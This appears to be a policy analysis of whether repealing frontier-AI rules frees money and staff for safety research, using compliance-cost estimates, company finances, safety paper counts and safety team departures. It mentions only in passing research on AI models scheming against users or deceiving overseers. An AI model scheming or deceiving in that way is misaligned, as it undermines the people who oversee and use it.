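One US government estimate does concern frontier developers. Under President Biden's order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large models and computing clusters, which it expected to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours.

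Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and believes that official estimates are usually too low. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was a serious underestimate. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that a company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart cites, found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and that another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

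As an alternative, Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. Their estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. The fourfold spread shows how uncertain the workload is, but chatbot guesses are not evidence of how much time companies would spend.

The California Legislature estimated that SB 53, the state's transparency law, would likely cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year. Such fiscal analyses are meant to protect the public budget and do not measure what companies pay.

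Rinehart, a critic of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, asked chatbots to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with it. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Even at $395 an hour, a market rate he quotes elsewhere for contract software engineers, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.1 million.

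His cost estimate was also based on an earlier version of the bill, and New York later brought the act closer to California's law. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer can meet the act's transparency reporting duty by publishing the required information in a system card, the document many developers already release with a new model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Repealing laws that mirror what companies already do would free little money.

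By these figures, a frontier developer that releases five very large models in a year would spend roughly $10 million on paperwork. That assumes €1.4 million per model, at $1.15 to the euro, plus Rinehart's highest first-year cost for New York and the payments executive's highest guess for federal reports. The total is probably too high, because one set of tests can satisfy several laws.

### What $10 million means to a frontier developer

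Anthropic has published fuller accounts than most of its rivals, first in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for those three months, which works out to $10 million about every 75 minutes.

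Ten million dollars is also small compared with what AI companies spent in earlier years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion, so $10 million would be 0.1 percent of them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development alone. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models. Compliance costs therefore look larger when compared with the cost of training one model than when compared with a company's total spending.

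Anthropic does not appear to be short of cash. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In June it held more cash in reserve than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion.

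Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Williams warns that it could struggle to pay if its revenue grows more slowly. But a company in that position would be short by billions, and $10 million would not change which research it could afford.

Computing power is scarcer, and the shortage added to Anthropic's costs in the third quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments. That computing power cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

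The same purchase shows that money can relieve the shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there was more they could buy. An extra $10 million would have increased Anthropic's short-term purchases that quarter by 0.2 percent.

The claim that deregulation frees resources for safety research is stronger when those resources are measured in researchers' time rather than money. The Future Society, a non-profit, calculates that compliance for each of the largest models takes two researchers or professional red-teamers a little over five months. Five such models a year would take about four and a half person-years of specialist work. The top salary in the calculation, €424,906, comes from an Anthropic job advertisement, and pay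 at that level suggests that such specialists are hard to find. Regaining four or five people would matter far more to a safety team of 30 than the money saved would matter to the company, provided that the company did return them to safety research.

These estimates all leave out delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a rule that delays its release by a day costs about $18 million in sales, more than the entire annual cost estimated above. Faster releases may therefore be repeal's most valuable benefit to a frontier developer. However, the gain would be ordinary revenue, not money set aside for safety research, and some of the lost days would have been spent on safety testing.

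### Smaller companies

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. Epoch AI broke down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The table annualizes their part-year figures and compares a $10 million bill with each company's spending.

| Company | Annual expenses | $10 million as a share of expenses | Annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
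|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 0.1% | $4.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Z.ai, from the first half of 2025 | $624 million | 1.6% | $54 million | 19% |
| MiniMax, from the first nine months of 2025 | $419 million | 2.4% | $71 million | 14% |

A smaller developer would pay less than the full $10 million because it would release fewer or smaller models, but its costs would not fall in proportion to its size. The Future Society calculates that a model with a hundredth of the computing power of a larger one costs more than half as much to bring into compliance, partly because the €360,000 for documents and quality management stays the same.

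Legislators have mainly responded by exempting small companies. California's law and New York's amended act impose their additional duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, about seven times MiniMax's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted, even before New York's amendment, that neither law was meant to reach small developers. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission says that only a handful of companies build them. Most of the rules written for frontier models therefore don't apply to the companies for which compliance would be most expensive relative to their size.

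They can still fall under the EU's high-risk duties, but the savings there are tiny. The Commission proposed lighter paperwork for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. It estimated that this would save each affected company about €2,000, enough to pay for little more than a day of a San Francisco safety researcher's time.

Uncertainty about the rules may burden a small company more than staff hours and fees do. In a 2025 consultation by the European Commission, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle to compliance, particularly for smaller companies. A start-up that cannot tell whether a rule applies may pay for legal advice, postpone a product or lose an investor, and none of the estimates includes those costs. Clearer guidance could reduce them even if no rules were repealed.

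### When repeal adds to safety research

Whether any of this money reaches safety research depends on two fractions. Let C be the cost of compliance, f the fraction of it that was itself safety research, and m the fraction of the freed money that the company puts into safety research after repeal. If the company stops all the work the rule required, safety research loses fC and gains mC:

Direct effect of repeal = mC − fC = (m − f)C

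Repeal raises spending on safety research only if m is larger than f. The effects below are in millions of dollars a year and assume that C is $10 million.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.27 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.03 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| m = 0.12 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| m = 0.5 | +5.0 | +4.0 | +2.3 | 0 |
| m = 1 | +10.0 | +9.0 | +7.3 | +5.0 |

f depends on the rule. It is close to zero for a duty to send quarterly reports, so ending that duty can only help, though very little. In contrast, under the rules whose costs The Future Society estimated, in-house researchers and red-teamers account for 27 percent of the cost for the largest models, and including outside evaluators would raise the share to 56 percent. Both figures are upper limits for f, because much of that work would be routine testing.

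A company might also continue the research voluntarily, in which case repeal would free only the rest of the money. With f at 0.27 and m at 0.12, repeal would free $7.3 million and add about $0.9 million to safety research, instead of causing the $1.5 million loss shown in the table. The formula also omits any research beyond the rule's requirements that a company does to satisfy a regulator. The weakened-incentives claim is mostly about this additional research.

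No direct evidence shows m, the share of freed money that companies would put into safety research. The European Commission hopes that companies will spend less time on compliance "and more on innovating and scaling up", which suggests that m is low. Existing budgets also suggest this. Computing power for research and development made up 42 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and safety's share of its research computing was about 6 percent in the company's one-week estimate. If companies divided freed money the same way, about 2.5 percent would go to computing power for safety research, or $250,000 out of $10 million, before counting salaries. For a company with plenty of cash, the fixed-cost argument implies that m could be zero.

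Job advertisements show where growing companies direct extra resources. In a study for Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers use AI. All research roles together made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

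Both companies were growing very fast and chose to recruit more salespeople than researchers. If they spent the money saved by a repeal the same way, and if safety researchers were among those 12 and 7 percent, m would be below 0.12 at Anthropic and below 0.07 at OpenAI.

The study supports that inference only loosely. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a job advertisement shows a role a company wants to fill but is weak evidence about its current staff, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Research hiring can also grow while its share of openings falls. Job counts also leave out computing power, which takes up much of a research budget. Customers and investors funded this hiring and expected sales in return. A company whose specialist staff were freed from compliance work would have more reason to move them into research than into sales, so m could be higher for staff time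 than for money.

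## Safety papers published before and after January 2025

Nine leading AI companies published 40 safety papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025, the year President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. A change of one paper supports neither the claim that deregulation frees resources for safety research nor the claim that it weakens incentives to do it. But large increases at some companies offset large decreases at others, and companies do not publish all their research.

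### Company papers in the AI Safety Index

These counts come from the AI Safety Index that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The list covers only research relevant to extreme risks, and it excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards (documents that describe a released model). Excluding model cards helps this comparison because companies increasingly write them to satisfy rules.

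| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | 2026 as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All nine companies | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| All except Anthropic | 15 | 29 | 21 | 16 | 38 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have no papers on the list in any year.

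Anthropic's output nearly doubled in 2025, while the other companies' combined output fell from 29 papers to 21. That 28 percent fall could support the weakened-incentives claim, but these other companies published 16 papers in the first five months of 2026, a faster pace than in any earlier year in the table. Anthropic's pace slowed slightly.

Chance could account for much of this. If papers appeared independently at a steady average rate, a fall at least as large as the one from 29 to 21 would happen about one time in six. A rise as large as the one in 2026 would happen about one time in twenty, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. The nine companies' combined output would have had to fall from 40 papers to about 24 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A policy could therefore cut published research by a fifth without causing a drop in these totals large enough to distinguish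 from chance.

The annual rates for 2026 are also easily skewed because they are extrapolated from five months of data. One extra paper in those months adds more than two to the annual rate, and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines.

AILabWatch compiled the papers published through July 2025, and the institute's own staff compiled those published later, so the change matters most for 2026. If the staff used slightly looser criteria for including papers, that could produce a rise like the one in 2026. Readers could estimate the size of this effect if both groups had covered the same few months, but the institute reports no overlap.

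The counts also do not reflect a paper's length or cost. Google DeepMind's 100-page account of its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence and a short note on one experiment would each count as one paper.

### Rising counts and falling shares

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog study from January 2026, estimated the safety share of publications at three companies. It used the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then counted each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to show how each company's safety share changed over time.

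The safety share rose at OpenAI, seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. In the Index, by contrast, OpenAI's number of safety papers fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose. Both sets of figures can be right if Anthropic's other publications grew even faster than its safety papers.

The author similarly suggests that Anthropic's product teams may just be posting more. Anthropic also publishes many safety findings only on a separate alignment site, which the study appears to have missed, so some of the apparent decline may come from where the company posts its work. The author thinks the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every item equally, even though a post on OpenAI's blog and an entry in DeepMind's index of papers represent quite different things. Titles are also a weak basis for classifying research, and 59 posts over ten years average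 only about six a year. The study therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI's priorities changed specifically in January 2025.

A company can even raise the safety share of its published research by publishing less. Suppose it does 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects a year and publishes them all, for a safety share of 20 percent. If it then keeps 60 of the capability projects secret from competitors, the share rises to 50 percent, although its researchers are doing the same work as before.

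### Safety research across the field

Larger studies cover thousands of papers, most of them by university researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except those of NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and on ethics.

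Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead searched for keywords in papers from six conferences. Its "security and safety" category is broader and includes protecting AI systems from cyberattack.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Silva's count at ten conferences | Stanford HAI's count at six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 (1.0%) | | 285 |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) | 276 |
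| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) | 521 |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 641 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 (8.3%) | | |

In all three studies, the sharpest acceleration came between 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. The first two found similar shares of accepted papers on safety, but they don't independently confirm each other because they cover many of the same papers and both used DeepSeek models to classify them. Silva also ran a second model from a different developer on a sample. The two models' decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research matched 98 percent of the time, but they matched less often on whether safety was a main purpose of the work.

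Stanford HAI's count grew by 23 percent in 2025. Silva's totals for the same six conferences show that the number of accepted papers grew by about 36 percent, so the share in Stanford's category fell from roughly 4.4 to 4.0 percent. Whether safety's share of research rose or fell in the first year of the new policy therefore depends on how safety research is defined. The other two studies use narrower definitions, which are closer to the research at issue here, and show a clear rise.

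The number of safety papers also depends on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to filter conference papers, and classified 2,874 as purely about safety. Silva's stricter definition leaves 2,182. Safety papers make up a smaller share of research outside the leading conferences. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that about 2 percent of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety.

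Much of the growth is in areas that companies have commercial reasons to study. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers in Silva's data. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The total could therefore rise even if researchers do very little work on the extreme risks that many supporters of regulation have in mind.

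Companies also account for a small part of the total. Of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 107 have authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, that is at most 10 percent of the papers. Most of the growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders that the study tracks. These papers are better evidence of what academics choose to study than of how companies respond to policy.

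*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies therefore published a good deal of this work while few binding rules applied to them. But this category includes anything that makes a model more reliable, which companies would want for their customers anyway. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use.

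### The fall in American papers

One series appears to show the number of American papers halving in 2025. Stanford HAI counted 788 American papers on responsible AI in 2024 and 394 in 2025. Responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. China's count rose from 322 to 812 over the same period.

The timing makes the change in American policy an unlikely cause of the reversal. Authors had to submit papers for ICLR 2025 by early October 2024, before the presidential election, and for ICML 2025 by the end of January 2025, within days of the revocation. By Silva's counts, those two conferences accepted 57 percent of the 2025 papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences. Researchers had therefore finished or nearly finished most of the work before the policy changed. The revocation also cannot explain why China's count more than doubled. Stanford HAI considers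 the reversal consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing.

### Research that companies do not publish

Publication counts would also mislead if companies did safety research without publishing it. Companies were becoming more secretive well before 2025. By early 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked and OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work, while Anthropic said it was still committed to publishing its safety research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publicly available research declined between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

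*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a researcher in a safety training programme, gathers accounts from current and former employees. It also describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad, including on safety. Google DeepMind's count in the Index fell from 13 papers in 2023 to 9 in 2025, and these restrictions could explain some of the fall even if the company did not cut research.

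Accounts from OpenAI conflict on how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, but allowed that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks.

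Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "safety". French-Owen described a large effort against practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, much of which would count here as product safety. Gao was talking about a smaller body of research.

Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that staff were generally free to publish but weighed each paper's benefit against the effort of writing it up. Ordinary reasons like this may explain most unpublished safety research. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working method for bypassing a released model's safeguards. There are few such accounts, and nobody has used them to estimate how much research stays private or whether the amount changed in January 2025.

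Regulation could discourage publication. The essay suggests that a company expecting stricter rules might keep its best safety methods secret so that it could comply sooner than its rivals. Deregulation would weaken that motive, so the number of papers could rise without any new research. But deregulation could also reduce the number of papers by removing pressure on companies to show the public what they had done. A change in the number of papers after a repeal is therefore ambiguous evidence of a change in research, even when the count is accurate.

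Companies share some knowledge without publishing papers. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. The public description of the agreement does not appear to cover alignment methods.

The Information (2026) referred in June to frontier companies publishing less research. In October, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent safety auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that it said protected confidential information. These restrictions apply to outsiders' reports, so they would barely affect the company counts in the Index, but they could reduce the number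 of safety findings published overall.

### Looking for a break at a policy date

A policy affects papers slowly because companies and funders must first change budgets and hire or reassign researchers, who then need time to run experiments and write. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives a rough idea of the delay. It brought enormous attention to AI, but safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose only from 1.0 to 1.5 percent in 2023 before reaching 4.2 percent in 2024. If a policy change took as long to show, the revocation of January 2025 would have had little effect on papers until 2026. A company can post findings on its own website without waiting for conference review, but a six-month embargo would cancel that advantage.

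President Biden's order of October 2023 probably did not cause the large rise of 2024, although he signed it just before. Authors had submitted their papers for ICLR 2024 about a month before he signed it, and the order required reports rather than research. Growth also continued after Trump revoked the order, which would be surprising if the order had caused it. Silva thinks the rise follows the growing prominence of AI safety among institutions in 2023, when the subject was attracting attention for many other reasons.

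The wider field can serve as a rough comparison group for the companies, since most academic authors never had duties under Biden's order. In 2023, the nine companies in the Index published about 22 papers for every 100 safety papers at the three conferences. The figure fell to 11 in 2024 and to 5.5 in 2025, so it halved in the year the order was revoked, as it had the year before. A comparison that started in 2024 would have shown only the second drop, which readers might have attributed to deregulation.

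The comparison is imperfect because the Index includes work that never reached a conference, some conference papers have company authors, and cuts to research grants could have affected American academics in 2025. Still, the ratio did not change abruptly at the policy date.

The 2026 figures are the first in which most papers likely reflect decisions made after the revocation. Safety's share of papers at ICLR and ICML reached 8.3 percent, and the companies' papers in the Index appeared at a rate of 58 a year, up from 41 in 2025. Both figures make a collapse in published safety research unlikely, but they do not show that deregulation caused the increase. By then, EU obligations for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 applied to several of the same companies, and Anthropic's Mythos model had given the industry new reasons to study dangerous capabilities.

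## Safety staff and teams at the leading companies

A change in policy should affect staffing before it affects published research, but the leading AI companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety. Outsiders rely on rough estimates, lists of teams, and news of people joining or leaving. The best-documented loss of safety staff, at OpenAI in 2024, happened while President Biden's order on AI was in force, so the order's revocation in January 2025 cannot have caused it.

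### Olson's count of 373

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. They made up about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

Olson called her figures a rough estimate, and Mentat notes that she did not define a safety role or say how she counted. A loose definition could include alignment researchers, red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff, many of whom do no safety research.

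The companies also vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

Even the total number of employees is uncertain. In February, Olson put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,000 (*Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, 2026). A blog post from March, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), puts it at about 1,500. Using the lower number would raise the four companies' safety share only from 3.4 to about 3.6 percent, so the definition of safety staff matters much more.

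A single count cannot show a trend, and a company's safety team can grow while its share of staff falls. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The table uses those totals and Mentat's figure of 200. The other staff numbers are invented to show what would happen if OpenAI also hired 50 more safety researchers.

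| | March 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Safety staff | 200 | 250 |
| Safety share of all staff | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Research staff, including safety | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Safety share of research staff | 20% | 21% |

OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep them at 4.4 percent of the company. Yet in this example safety researchers become a slightly larger share of the research staff, because most of the new employees work elsewhere. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles made up a growing share of job openings at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, so a fall in safety staff as a share of all employees may only mean that a company is hiring salespeople. Safety researchers' share of the research staff better indicates a company's research priorities, but no company publishes the numbers needed to calculate it.

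### OpenAI's losses in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power.

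Leike said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company's priorities, and the promise it broke had been voluntary. Biden's order did not require companies to keep a safety team or give one computing power.

More people left OpenAI over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left by August. Goldman names ten people who resigned that year, including co-founder John Schulman.

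Kokotajlo had himself quit in April, so he no longer had an insider's view when he gave the count. His count also covered only the members of the original group who remained, not any replacements OpenAI had hired. Some members of the dissolved team moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, and other employees worked on the safety of existing products. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

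The departures continued in October, when Miles Brundage left OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026).

All of this happened while Biden's order was in force. Brundage left before the presidential election, so even an expected repeal is a poor explanation. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI became more commercial. He said his own concerns began before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and quickly rehired him. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats then, less than a month after Biden signed the order.

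The 2024 staff losses show that commercial pressure and a dispute over who runs a company can halve a research group without any change in the law. They are therefore not evidence that regulation drives safety researchers away, and later losses are not evidence that deregulation does. The effect of policy would have to be very large to be distinguishable from these other causes.

Some researchers who left OpenAI continued their work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) called the company the main beneficiary of safety researchers' frustration with their employers. These moves are consistent with the paper counts in the AI Safety Index, which fell at OpenAI in 2025 and nearly doubled at Anthropic, though a few researchers changing jobs could explain only part of Anthropic's increase. A study of OpenAI alone would count as lost some work that had moved to a competitor.

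### Resignations and dismissals in 2026

A second cluster of departures came in February 2026, a year after the revocation. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In his departure letter, quoted by Intelligibberish, he described "constant pressures to set aside what matters most".

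OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month, after 16 months. Its seven members took other jobs in the company, and their leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. The team was meant to make sure OpenAI's work benefited humanity, a broader purpose than safety research. Closing it may have reduced OpenAI's research only slightly, or not at all, if the members had been doing other work or took their projects with them.

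Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, gave a reason that bears directly on the weakened-incentives claim. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would do them too much harm. This is the mechanism in the race models, described by someone who had worked at one of the competing companies. However, Benton did not blame the repeal of any rule, and companies were already competing while Biden's order was in force. He was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, so the wider field kept his expertise.

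The resignation that drew the most attention was a loss to capability research, not to safety staff. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September received 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from very large amounts of data. His warning about the risks of AI may still have influenced public opinion.

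On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

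Three people would be only 1.5 percent of a safety staff of 200, but their dismissals could matter more through their effect on everyone who stayed. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In August 2024, Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, so that complaint also predates the revocation.

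The 2026 departures came after the change in federal policy, which is consistent with the weakened-incentives claim. But by then the companies were several times larger than in early 2024, so more people could resign. A company with 200 safety staff that loses a tenth of them in an ordinary year loses 20 people, even if it replaces them all. To detect an effect of policy, researchers would need the rate of departures before and after January 2025, but the public record contains only announced or reported departures.

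### Hiring and new teams

Departures attract more coverage than hires. Lempel, who compiled a list of people leaving OpenAI, warned against drawing strong conclusions from it because he had not recorded new hires in the same way. He added that companies often cannot discuss personnel matters publicly, and that LinkedIn profiles are a poor guide to how much someone contributed.

The leading companies recruited for safety after the revocation. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of the company's Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. That job combines alignment with product design, so he counts as a safety researcher only under some definitions.

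Anthropic also introduced its Safeguards Research team in 2025. Sharma left the team a year later, and a list of departures would include his exit but not the team's creation.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had several teams focused mainly on technical safety research, with leaders for safety systems and for alignment. The teams' work included interpretability, dangerous-capability testing, automating alignment research, and preventing models from scheming against their users. Much of this overlaps with what the Superalignment team was set up to study, so OpenAI did not abandon the subject when it closed that team. However, a list of projects doesn't show whether more or fewer people work on them than before.

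Some of the new money is outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to health research and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. A core focus of that investment is AI resilience, which includes foundational safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI founder, moved to the foundation to lead its AI resilience work. His move would show up as a departure in a count of OpenAI's employees, even though its purpose was to expand that work.

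None of these accounts describes a company moving people from compliance work into safety research after a repeal. The freed-resources claim predicts such transfers, and they would be the most useful evidence for it. Companies could make them without announcing them, but rapid growth and rising concern about AI would explain the new teams and hires equally well.

### Growth across the whole field

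Safety research also takes place at non-profits, universities, start-ups and government institutes. By one estimate, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. This is growth of about 26 percent a year, compared with 21 percent a year in a curve fitted to the period since 2010. Over the same three years, the number in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from about 100 to 500.

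Total employment at the leading companies grew much faster. The Information reported, apparently in late 2023, that OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770 employees since February and Anthropic from 85 to 300 since the start of the year. By early 2026 OpenAI was nearly six times as large as when that report appeared, and Anthropic was five to seven times as large. If a company's safety staff grew only as fast as the wider field, their share of its workforce would have fallen sharply, both while Biden's order was in force and afterward.

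Commenters found several problems with the estimate of the field:

- It covers people at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out many academics and others who do similar work without using the label.
- It probably misses dozens of organisations, including Chinese research institutes.
- It may overcount some research centres. An employee of one centre listed with 25 people guessed that about a quarter of them did relevant work on governing very advanced AI.

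The estimate relies on an AI research tool to find organisations and on their websites to judge how many people work there. It acknowledges that some figures could be too high or too low. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

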